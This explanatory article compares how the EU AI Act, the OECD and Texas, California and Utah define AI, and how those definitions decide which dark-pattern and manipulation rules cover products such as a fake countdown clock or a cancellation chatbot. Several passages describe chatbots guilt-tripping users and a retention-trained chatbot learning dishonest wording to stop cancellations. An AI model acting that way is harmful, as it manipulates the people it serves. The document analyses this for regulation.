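# How legal definitions of AI decide which manipulation rules apply

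## Dark patterns, AI and the two ways to write a manipulation rule

Websites, apps and chatbots can push people to buy things, subscribe to services or disclose information when they otherwise would not. Lawmakers have written two kinds of rule against this. One applies only to software that counts as artificial intelligence (AI), as in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The other applies to a practice, such as misleading a shopper, whatever software carries it out. The rules that apply to a product therefore depend partly on how a law defines AI, and definitions differ between the EU, the American states and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member governments.

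Suppose a shop's website shows a fifteen-minute countdown beside the words "offer ends soon". When the clock reaches zero, the price stays the same, and a shopper who returns the next day finds the clock back at fifteen minutes. A programmer can write this in a few lines of code. Now suppose a subscription service uses a chatbot to handle cancellations. Its makers trained it on past conversations and scored it higher whenever a customer stayed. After many rounds of training, it gives whatever replies tend to keep people from leaving, which might be a discount for one customer and an appeal to guilt for another. Both products may manipulate the people who use them, but only the chatbot is clearly AI.

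Both have real counterparts. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur and colleagues, 2019) used an automated browser to search about 11,000 shopping websites. The browser then revisited the sites with countdown timers and other changing messages every four hours for five days, so that the researchers could tell which messages were deceptive. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six chatbot apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. The researchers had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. One typical reply was "You're leaving already?" and another tempted the user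 with a selfie they had not yet seen. The test recorded only what the apps wrote, so it cannot show whether a model had learned these tactics or a programmer had scripted them.

### What counts as a dark pattern

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. It means an interface design that uses deception, pressure or obstruction to get users to make choices they would not otherwise make. The OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022) gives regulators a working definition. It covers business practices that use digital choice architecture (roughly, the way a screen arranges options and information) and that "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice". According to the definition, these practices often deceive, coerce or manipulate consumers and are likely to harm them, though the harm may be impossible to measure.

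The definition does not require intent, since designers may not realise that a page works this way. It also does not require deception or specify a kind of software, so the clock and the chatbot can both satisfy it.

The OECD sorts dark patterns into seven categories. Five of them cover most of what matters for the comparison of laws:

| Type | Example | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A countdown clock on a deal that does not expire | The habit of valuing scarce things more |
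| Obstruction | A subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end | Inertia, limited time and willpower |
| Sneaking | A compulsory fee that first appears at the last step of checkout | Limited attention, and reluctance to abandon effort already spent |
| Interface interference | A preselected extra, or a decline button reading "No, I like paying full price" | The pull of defaults and of wording |
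| Nagging | Repeated requests to turn on location tracking | Limited time and willpower |

The other two are forced action and social proof. *Types of dark patterns*, a guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada that uses the same seven categories, illustrates forced action with news sites that make readers open an account to read an article. Social proof covers notices about what other customers are buying, whether true, out of date or invented.

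Commentators disagree about what counts as a dark pattern. A clock that counts down to a real deadline gives useful information, and some would not call it a dark pattern. Prices ending in 99 also play on a bias, but shoppers and regulators have long tolerated them. The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz, whose proposal the OECD describes, would call a design a dark pattern if it more than doubled the share of people who accept the offer, compared with a neutral version of the same screen. Other researchers object that every layout steers people somewhat, so no neutral version exists.

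This dispute helps explain why counts of dark patterns vary so much. Mathur and colleagues found them on about 11% of the sites they searched, using a crawler that could read text but not judge colour or layout. The OECD also reports a study in which people checked 240 popular apps by hand and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them. ITEdgeNews' *Protecting consumers in the digital age* reports an OECD survey of more than 35,000 people in 20 countries, in which nine in ten consumers had been affected. These figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other, but even the lowest suggests that dark patterns are an ordinary feature of online commerce.

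### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and coercion

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves. Suppose a customer tries to cancel a service in a chat. Telling them "If you leave, you lose your old price" is persuasion if it is true, because it gives them a reason to weigh, and deception if it is false. Refusing to release their own photographs unless they stay is coercion, because it leaves them no acceptable alternative. "I thought we were friends" offers no reason and makes no threat. It works through unwarranted guilt, and most people would call that manipulation.

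The categories overlap, and philosophers have not agreed on where manipulation begins. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes it as pervasive and still not well understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out three main accounts. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, and an influential version adds that it must be hidden from its target. That version fits subliminal messages but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. The second treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a false belief, a misplaced emotion or attention to the wrong thing. This covers guilt trips but not nagging. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging but not pure misdirection. Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers the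 familiar cases but does not explain what the two have in common.

A legislator's choice among these accounts determines which products the rule covers. The restarting clock tricks users, so a ban on deception would cover it. The cancellation chatbot can apply much of its pressure openly, by pleading or asking repeatedly, and a ban limited to deceptive or hidden techniques would miss that. The OECD sees the same weakness in existing consumer law, where a button that shames the user may escape a prohibition on deception because nothing about it is false. Statutes define manipulation in different ways, and some don't define it at all.

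### Fixed-rule software and learned systems

The countdown clock is fixed-rule software, which means it only carries out rules that people have written in full. It starts at fifteen minutes when someone opens the page, counts down second by second, and stops at zero. It doesn't check whether the visitor has been there before, so it starts again on each visit. Anyone who can read the code can work out in advance what every visitor will see. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give other examples of software that follows "fixed human-programmed rules", including standard spreadsheets and a database that lists everyone who bought a certain product last month.

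A learned system gets at least part of its behaviour from patterns found in data. One of the Commission's examples is an email spam filter. People label emails as spam or not spam, rather than writing rules for what spam looks like, and a training procedure adjusts the filter until its sorting agrees with the labels. The filter then applies the same patterns to new mail. Language models, the technology behind most current chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text in large collections of writing. Training by trial and error can shape them further. The system produces an output, receives a score, and shifts towards the kinds of output that score well. If a high score means that the customer did not cancel, training will favour any wording that keeps customers from cancelling, even if it is dishonest.

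Responsibility therefore looks different in the two cases. Somebody wrote the rule that restarts the clock, but the chatbot's makers may have chosen only the goal of fewer cancellations, without writing the guilt trip into their code. The OECD notes that the same can happen with page layouts, where an algorithm that optimises the design may produce a dark pattern that no human designer put there.

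"Learned" and "AI" do not mean the same thing in law. "Learned" describes how software came to behave as it does, while whether software counts as an AI system depends on the wording of a particular statute. The European Commission, for example, counts some medical expert systems as AI although they reason from knowledge that doctors supplied, and it excludes a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average although it relies on data.

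Many products also mix the two kinds of software because each suits different tasks. Fixed rules are cheap and predictable, which suits prices, refunds and legal notices. Learned systems can handle inputs that programmers couldn't list in advance, such as a customer's typed complaint. A subscription service might use a learned system to predict who is about to cancel and then show those people a scripted offer.

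An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues used the opposite arrangement. The 1,161 participants in the final analysis chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion that ran on the language model GPT-4. When they said goodbye, the program inserted one of six prewritten replies, five of them manipulative, which the researchers had taken from their test of the companion apps. The manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did. These replies were fixed, but they appeared in a conversation that a machine-learning system had made plausible, and participants had no way to tell which text was prewritten. It is hard to say whether the AI manipulated anyone, and the answer depends on whether one considers the reply alone or the whole product.

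A company can also mix learned and fixed-rule software in the way it builds a page. Online businesses run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and keep the version that sells more. Machine learning can help run these tests, and the OECD expects that algorithms may gradually replace the people who now run them. The winning page might be entirely static, with a large "Accept" button and a faint "Decline". A shopper would then be using fixed-rule software whose design a learned system had selected.

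### Technology rules and behaviour rules

A technology rule against manipulation has two conditions. The software must be of a defined kind, and it must do something the rule forbids. The EU AI Act, for example, covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system, which depends on whether the software infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. The countdown clock doesn't meet that definition, however many shoppers it misleads. The cancellation chatbot does, but the European Commission states that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, so a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot does something the Act forbids.

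A behaviour rule applies to a practice or its effect, whatever produces it. The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020 defines a dark pattern as a user interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice", and consent that a business obtains through one does not count. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 similarly covers practices by online platforms that impair choice "either purposefully or in effect". That wording fits the chatbot whose makers chose only a goal, because nobody has to prove that they intended the guilt trip.

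Behaviour rules are also limited in scope. California's rule on consent is part of a privacy law, and the EU's rule applies to online platforms, so neither covers every misleading clock. Both behaviour rules and technology rules leave room for dispute over where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a technology rule adds a second dispute over what AI is. However, a technology rule lets legislators single out products thought to be especially risky and leave ordinary software alone.

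The best first step in finding out which rules apply to a product is to classify its software separately under each law that might apply, because the same program can be an AI system under one statute and not under another. If the product mixes scripted and learned parts, this includes deciding whether they form one system. The second step is to apply the AI-specific rules wherever the software counts as AI, checking each rule's other conditions, such as the harm it requires or the type of chatbot it covers. The third is to check the general rules on unfair practices, consent and cancellation. This is necessary in every case, because a countdown clock that no AI law covers may still break consumer law. The gaps can be judged only after these three steps. They include harmful conduct that no rule covers and identical conduct that the law treats differently because of the code behind it.

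## How to test whether software is an AI system under the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system, in wording that closely follows an earlier OECD text. In the guidelines it adopted on 29 July 2025, numbered C(2025) 5053, the European Commission divides the definition into seven elements. The countdown clock from the previous section meets most of them:

| Element | What it requires | Does the countdown clock meet it? |
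|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | The system runs on computers | Yes |
| Autonomy | It has some independence from human involvement | Probably |
| Adaptiveness | Nothing: a system "may" keep learning after release | No, but it doesn't have to |
| Objectives | It has a goal, whether explicit or implicit | Yes |
| Inference | It works out from its input how to generate outputs | No |
| Outputs | It produces something like a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision | Arguably, since it displays a message |
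| Influence | Its outputs can affect a physical or virtual environment | Yes |

Most of these elements exclude very little software. Villalobos-Quesada observes in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* that spell checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers built entirely on human-written rules can be machine-based, have objectives, produce outputs and influence their surroundings.

The autonomy requirement is easy to meet. It rules out software that people operate entirely by hand, but a program that waits for someone to type in data still has autonomy if it then produces an output by itself. The European Commission adds that no human should have "explicitly and exactly specified" that output. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) points out that this phrase might mean that software running only on human-written rules has no autonomy,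 which would make autonomy almost the same test as inference. If the phrase doesn't mean that, ordinary automation is enough, and a clock would have autonomy.

Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptiveness is optional. A chatbot that never learns from conversations after its release is still an AI system.

The objectives element also excludes little, but its distinction between a system's objective and its intended purpose is useful for assessing manipulation. The objective is the internal goal the system works towards, which can differ from the intended purpose, the use its provider has in mind. For example, the company behind the cancellation chatbot may describe its purpose as handling cancellations, while the training rewarded replies that kept customers subscribed.

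That leaves inference, which decides most cases.

### Recital 12 and the expert system

Engineers often use "inference" to mean running a trained model on a new input. The European Commission reads the Act's phrase "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, to also cover the building phase, when a system derives a model from data. It also does not require every element of the definition to be present throughout a system's life. A spam filter that stopped learning years ago therefore still counts as an AI system.

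Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, lists two kinds of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. It excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that the definition covers logic- and knowledge-based systems. These include expert systems, although the recital's exclusion seems to rule them out because people write everything in them. In a medical expert system, for example, doctors might supply several hundred statements that link symptoms, test results and diseases. A program called an inference engine takes one patient's symptoms, finds the statements that match, treats their conclusions as new facts, and looks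 for further matches until it reaches a diagnosis. People wrote every statement, but nobody wrote down the diagnosis for this combination of symptoms, and perhaps nobody foresaw it. The clock's rule, by contrast, already specifies what will appear on the screen. This difference is probably the best way to reconcile the two halves of the recital.

The boundary is unclear, however. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, argues that it is plainly contradictory to exclude rules that only humans defined but include expert systems. It also found no obvious logic in the examples in the European Commission's first version of the guidelines, from February 2025. The July text has the same problem. It lists sorting, searching and matching among the operations by which knowledge-based AI can "reason", but excludes a database that sorts and filters customers. It also refers in passing to "certain non-AI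 medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from those it counts as AI.

A scripted cancellation process can raise the same doubt. If a customer clicks "too expensive" and the program shows the one screen written for that answer, the program is fixed-rule software. But if an engine combines hundreds of rules about payment history, past complaints and stated reasons to produce an argument that nobody had assigned to that customer, it begins to resemble the doctors' system.

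### The four groups that the Commission excludes

Some software can infer a little and still fall outside the definition, according to the European Commission, because it has limited capacity to "analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". The guidelines contain four groups of excluded systems:

| Group | One of the Commission's examples | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | A learned model that approximates cloud physics so that a weather simulation runs faster | It improves computing performance and does not go beyond basic data processing |
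| Basic data processing | A dashboard of total sales, regional averages and trends | It involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a preset formula | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | A forecast that always gives a stock's historical average price | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

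The Commission's exclusion of the sales dashboard is the easiest to accept, because the dashboard summarises sales without recommending how to increase them. That reason would no longer apply if the dashboard recommended which customers to target.

The chess program is harder to classify. The Commission's stated reason for excluding it is that it has no "data-driven learning", but that would also exclude the medical expert system, which doesn't learn either. The Commission elsewhere lists "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that enable inference, and a chess program of this type works by searching. Nobody wrote down its move for each position, just as nobody wrote down the medical system's diagnosis for each patient.

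The exclusions for optimisation and simple prediction cause a different problem, because both can cover software that learns from data. Most of the argument has been about these two exclusions, and much of it concerns one statistical method.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or a subscriber will cancel. The modeller picks the inputs, and the method multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum *z* into a probability:

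P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a subscription service predicts cancellations using only the number of weeks since a customer last logged in, and fitting the formula to past data gives *z* = −2 + 0.5 × weeks. The estimated probability of cancelling is about 27% after two weeks away (*z* = −1) and about 73% after six (*z* = 1). People chose the input and the shape of the formula, but the −2 and the 0.5 came from the data. The service could then show a scripted appeal to every customer whose estimated probability is above 50%.

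Whether this model is an AI system depends partly on how one reads one of the European Commission's exclusions. The Commission excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude regression itself, or only tools that speed up the calculation of a regression, not regression itself. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant the second.

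The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, takes a similar view. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) responds to the February version, but the passages it criticises are the same in the July text. The ICCL relies on the Commission's own distinction between making a system compute more efficiently and adjusting the model it uses to make decisions. A regression that helps decide who receives public benefits falls into the second category, so the ICCL concludes that the Act covers it.

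The ICCL also finds that the Commission's guidelines contradict recital 12. Under the recital, a capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission writes that the excluded models have the capacity to infer but do not transcend basic data processing. If the recital is right, no such models can exist. This is a serious objection because a guideline cannot amend the Act it interprets.

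Two of the Commission's criteria look weak for other reasons. The Commission suggests that long and established use may indicate that a system performs only basic data processing. The ICCL replies that age should be irrelevant, and the Commission's own examples support this, since it counts trained spam filters as AI even though they have been in common use for more than twenty years. The performance criterion is stranger, because software can fall outside the definition "due to its performance" if a basic statistical rule would do as well, even where the software uses machine learning. Read literally, this would exclude an elaborate neural network that turned out to predict no better than an average. A company could not classify its product until it had tested it, and the classification might change as its customers changed. The Commission also gives no threshold for doing "as well".

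Poretschkin's more workable scale grades learned systems by what the data determine. At level 0 the data determine nothing. At level 1 the data set the numbers in a formula that people have fixed, as in the subscription example. At level 2 they also select among options that people have listed, such as which inputs to use. At level 3 they determine the structure, and at level 4, which includes language models, they also shape how the system represents its inputs. Poretschkin places level 0 outside the definition and levels 3 and 4 inside it, and finds levels 1 and 2 unclear. The scale leaves out expert systems because they don't learn from data.

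To try it out, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same records of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression in the last step. For one scorecard, an algorithm chose which features to include and how to divide features such as income into brackets. For the other, people made those choices using statistical tables. The first reached level 3 and the second only level 1. Yet they were almost equally good at ranking borrowers who would default above those who would not, scoring 0.852 and 0.850 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one feature, the number of payments 30 to 59 days late, both scorecards used identical brackets and assigned points that differed by no more than one.

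A system's performance is therefore weak evidence of how its makers built it. The result is also awkward for the definition, because two applicants could receive nearly the same score for nearly the same reasons, yet only one of them would clearly be dealing with an AI system.

### What can be said for the exclusions

Recital 12 requires a definition that distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems", so the Commission had to exclude some software. An average is a number estimated from data, and if every such number made software AI, a shop that ordered stock according to last month's average sales would be running an AI system. The Commission was sensible to exclude trivial predictors, though performance is an odd reason for doing so.

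The European Central Bank (2026) makes the best case for leaving out regression, in an opinion on a proposal to amend the Act. It argues that a limited and stable set of parameters fully explains how a regression works, that banks have long used such models under close supervision, and that the Act's stricter duties are aimed at opaque systems. Similarly, Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be meant for new technologies whose risks people do not yet understand.

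However, the European Central Bank asked lawmakers only to remove stand-alone regressions used for credit scoring from the "high-risk" category, which carries extra duties, not to exempt them from the definition of AI. It accepted that a regression inside a more complex AI system would need assessment as part of the whole. Its argument concerns how heavily to regulate a transparent model, and a transparent model can still be AI. The argument is also weaker for manipulation, because the customers a subscription service's model selects for a guilt trip never see its weights, even if the company's analysts understand them all.

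On the text alone, the ICCL has the better argument, because logistic regression learns from data how to achieve an objective, which is how recital 12 describes machine learning. A company that relies on the exclusion for a model that scores people is therefore taking a risk. The opposite reading is not absurd, though, and in November 2025 ECB Banking Supervision noted, beside a chart of the methods used by 13 banks, that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression was AI under the Act.

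### What has changed since the guidelines

The guidelines are not binding, so market surveillance authorities and national courts can depart from them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, made the first formal amendments to the Act, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Its most important change was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, and it seems to have left the definition of an AI system unchanged. The Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL had complained that the proposal did not change the definition, and asked for an express exclusion of linear and logistic regression. In its FAQ, the European Commission now gives the postponed dates but still quotes Article 3(1) in its original words and refers readers to the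 guidelines.

Two Bulgarian cases before the Court of Justice involve the Act. In one, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the automatic calculation of the fees was automated decision-making under the Act, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). A program that only multiplies usage by a tariff would be fixed-rule software, so this case could be a useful test of the definition's lower boundary. In the other, a dispute between insurers, an expert witness used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Bulgarian court asks whether a "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence".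 That wording groups automation with AI, which the definition separates.

EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the insurers' case as pending. The Court may answer both cases without saying much about inference. Both rely on Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but Smith (2026) argues in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither can yet succeed on that basis. Regulators have had little time to clarify what counts as inference, since enforcement of the Act began only in August 2026. Some countries, including the Netherlands, have published their own guidance, and Villalobos-Quesada warns that national authorities could interpret the same definition differently.

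### Questions for a product team

Villalobos-Quesada turned the seven elements of the Act's definition into a list of yes-or-no questions, each with an explanation, and applied it to a medical tool that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers had chosen the tool's inputs, and a logistic regression had set the weights. Development clearly involved inference, but in use the tool only performs a calculation that a person could do by hand. The exercise did not settle whether the tool is an AI system. A team with a similar product should expect the same, and should record the result as "unresolved" if it reaches no firm answer.

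A shorter sequence is enough for most products:

1. Which components shape what the user sees or receives, including any that the team used only during development? Looking at the final component alone can mislead, as it would with the scorecard whose brackets came from an algorithm.
2. Did any of them learn from data? If the data built the structure of the model, or if the product runs on a language model, treat it as an AI system. If the data only set the numbers in a fixed formula or chose among listed options, the answer is uncertain.
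3. If nothing learned from data, do the written rules state each output, or does the software combine encoded knowledge to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down? Only the latter points towards AI.
4. If one of the four exclusions seems to apply, does the Commission's reason for it fit this product, or does the product merely resemble the example?
5. Would a different answer change what the company has to do?

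If a practice might be prohibited under the Act, Data Protection Report advises companies to focus on whether it is prohibited rather than whether the tool is AI. This can save a good deal of work. Fines for prohibited practices run up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and such a practice is likely to cause trouble under other laws anyway. But being too cautious wastes time, since a team that labels every spreadsheet formula as AI will have to do paperwork for harmless software.

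The records should let an outsider check the answers. For written rules, they should include the rules themselves, their authors and their version history. For learned components, they should include a description of the training data, the list of inputs and who chose them, the settings of any automated selection, and the date the model stopped learning. A team that relies on the simple-prediction exclusion should also keep a test comparing its model with a plain average.

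The team should record what people changed in a model, not just that someone reviewed it. In the credit example, Poretschkin found that merging two similar income brackets would preserve the structure learned from data, while replacing all the brackets with ones chosen by people would remove it. The team should also keep the scoring rule used in training, because it shows the system's objective even if the company describes the product differently.

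## How the OECD and US state definitions draw the line

The inference test in the EU AI Act comes from the OECD, whose member countries added the word "infers" to their definition of an AI system in November 2023. Texas and California have since written most of the OECD's definition into their own laws. Utah's general definition resembles the OECD's 2019 version, and Colorado has abandoned AI as the basis of its main law on automated decisions. None of these states has an equivalent of the EU's recital 12 or the European Commission's guidelines, so the same product can count as AI under one law but not under another with a nearly identical definition.

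### What the OECD changed in 2023

The OECD adopted its first definition in May 2019 as part of its AI Principles, a set of recommendations to governments. When its members revised the text four years later, the OECD published a reason for each change:

| Element | 2019 | 2023 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system can pursue a goal that nobody wrote into its code |
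| Inference | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input matters, and it includes rules as well as data |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | The same list with "content" added | Generative AI should clearly count |
| Environments | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing once people use them |

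The change to objectives matters most for manipulation. Suppose a chatbot trained to imitate transcripts of a company's sales staff learned to make customers feel guilty. Under the 2019 wording, the company could argue that no human had defined that objective, but this argument no longer works under the 2023 wording. The OECD gives the example of ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its replies.

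In the OECD's explanation, a system infers how to generate outputs when it takes input from its environment and computes an output by passing that input through one or more models. This test is easy to meet, so whether a system qualifies depends on what counts as a model. The OECD did not add "infers" to exclude simple software. The EU borrowed the same phrase but used recital 12 to exclude such software.

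### Rules that people wrote

In March 2024 the OECD published an explanatory memorandum on the new definition (OECD, 2024). The OECD's *What is AI?*, a companion article, summarises it. The memorandum covers both machine learning and systems that reason from knowledge supplied by people, and it allows for models built by hand.

It also explains that a system can have an objective, in the OECD's sense, that is only implicit in rules written by people. For example, a driving system might contain the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." The rule's purpose, such as avoiding accidents, isn't stated anywhere in the software, even if the designer had it in mind.

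This example illustrates objectives, not inference, and a driving system does much more than apply one rule, so the example does not turn every if-then rule into AI. The countdown clock also has an implicit objective, to hurry the shopper, but it has no model for processing input. The definition therefore probably excludes it, though the memorandum does not settle the point.

The OECD and the European Commission seem to disagree on some other products, although their definitions are almost the same. The OECD cites Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an example of AI. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, and it found good moves largely by calculating how the game might continue. The Commission's guidelines exclude a chess program that appears to work in much the same way. The OECD's memorandum also lists "simple classifiers" among AI systems with explicit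 objectives. A logistic regression that sorts subscribers into likely leavers and likely stayers is a simple classifier, but the Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether it counts as AI.

The OECD describes a continuum and does not claim to have found a sharp boundary between AI and other software. It notes that software that reads printed text from images uses textbook AI methods, though most people no longer think of it as AI. The definition deliberately covers both simple and complex systems. According to the memorandum, a simple system can still be risky, although it may be easier to show that it is safe. For use in a specific context, "additional criteria may be needed to narrow or otherwise tailor the definition".

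### Why a broad definition causes trouble in a prohibition

A broad definition does little harm in a set of principles. If the OECD's definition covers a shop's formula for ordering stock, the shop should consider whether the formula is safe and transparent, which may take a few minutes. A government can narrow the definition if it is too broad for a particular law. Leaving out an important technology would be a worse mistake than covering too much, because the principles have to last as technology changes.

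In a prohibition, the same definition helps determine whom the state can punish. Texas can seek between $80,000 and $200,000 for each violation of its AI law that a court finds impossible to cure. A company needs to know whether the law applies before it releases a product, and a definition that treats AI as a continuum doesn't settle that. Enforcers must also prove that the software is AI before the conduct matters, and a judge who finds it absurd to call a spreadsheet AI may narrow the definition in a way that also exempts products that do more harm.

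The effect of a broad definition depends on the rest of the rule. The Texas ban on manipulation applies only to people who intentionally aim to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime, so it is unlikely to affect makers of ordinary spreadsheets, even if the definition covers their software. If a law banned "manipulative AI" with no further conditions, its reach would depend far more on how it defined AI.

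### Texas and California

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to ...". The definition keeps the OECD's reference to explicit and implicit objectives but drops autonomy and adaptiveness, and it has no list of exclusions. Under another clause, courts must read the law broadly to promote its purposes, which include protecting people from foreseeable risks and advancing responsible AI development.

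The first version of the bill before the Texas Legislature, in March 2025, limited AI systems to machine learning and similar techniques that "use data to train statistical models". That would have excluded the medical expert system, which doesn't learn from data. The attorney general could argue that legislators removed the training requirement because they wanted to cover such systems. A defendant could reply that legislators only wanted the standard international wording, and that the word "infers" must still exclude some systems.

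Both arguments have some force, but they lead to different results for different products. The Texas definition probably covers the expert system, which reaches conclusions that nobody wrote, but probably not the countdown clock, which only counts down and infers nothing. Texas has neither recital 12's exclusion of systems based on rules defined solely by people nor its express inclusion of knowledge-based systems, so the answer depends on the ordinary meaning of "infers" and the instruction to read the law broadly.

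California was dealing with inconsistent definitions across its own bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024), an analysis written for an April hearing, counted 63 bills and resolutions that mentioned AI that session, up from 13 the session before. Several used the OECD's 2019 wording, while one defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence processes by machines. The committee wanted a single broad definition that individual bills could narrow for their own purposes, which is close to what the OECD's memorandum recommends.

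California's Assembly Bill 2885 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the privacy group EPIC. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California (2024) AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024), defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". The committee traced "engineered or" to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and thought the phrase might cover future AI made from biological matter. The definition does not mention adaptiveness or give examples of outputs.

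The background documents support two readings. In its analysis, the committee uses "model inference" to distinguish AI from other software, and describes a model as something a machine-learning tool develops during training. On that reading, the expert system is not AI in California. But the committee also chose the wording to match the OECD's, and the OECD counts knowledge-based systems as AI. A court could adopt either reading, but the second seems stronger because alignment was a stated purpose of the bill and the passage on training reads more like a short introduction to machine learning than a limit on the law.

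The same section of California's code also defines an "automated decision system", and excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases, among other things, from that definition. These exclusions do not apply to the definition of AI, so a trained spam filter can be AI in California without being an automated decision system. Under the definition, automated decision systems can derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". Listing statistical modelling separately from AI does not show that it, or logistic regression as one form of it, falls outside AI, because the same reasoning would also exclude machine learning.

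California's definition has an effect only where another statute uses it, as the provisions on social media reports and deepfakes in AB 2885 did. AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) repeats the definition in a Civil Code provision on legal defences. A product team in California therefore has to find the statute that uses the definition and check whether that statute narrows it.

### Utah

Utah defines AI broadly and generative AI much more narrowly. The *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended 2026) treats a machine-based system as AI if it makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence its surroundings. This definition mentions neither objectives nor inference. Read literally, it covers a program that decides whether a customer qualifies for a discount, even if a person wrote every rule in it. Utah's code does not use the same definition throughout. The policing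 provision in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 53-25-901* (2026) includes the OECD's 2019 phrase about human-defined objectives.

Utah's consumer disclosure rules use the narrower term, generative AI. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limits that term to AI technology that is "trained on data", is designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer, and produces "non-scripted outputs" similar to those a human would create, with little or no human oversight.

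The expert system doesn't meet the definition because it wasn't trained on data, and a menu of fixed answers doesn't meet it because the answers are scripted. An image generator that doesn't converse probably doesn't qualify either, although most people would call it generative AI. It was more likely to qualify under the Utah Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), the version in force until May 2025, which required only that the system interact with a person through text, audio or visual communication.

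Mixed products are harder to classify. In a cancellation service, for example, a language model might read each customer's message and pick one of forty replies that employees wrote. The model learned from data and the exchange feels like a conversation, but the service is probably not generative AI in Utah because the customer sees only scripted text. It would very likely be an AI system in Texas and the EU, because the model infers which reply to send. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote most of the companion's conversation, so the product as a whole would meet Utah's definition even though the researchers had written its manipulative goodbyes in advance.

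Utah's separate definition of a mental health chatbot is clearer on this point. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), the definition excludes technology that "only provides scripted output", so a few prewritten messages would not exempt a product.

Because Utah's definition requires unscripted output, its disclosure rules don't cover harmless menus and automatic replies. A company can also avoid the definition by having employees write the guilt trips, which may work just as well on customers.

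### Colorado

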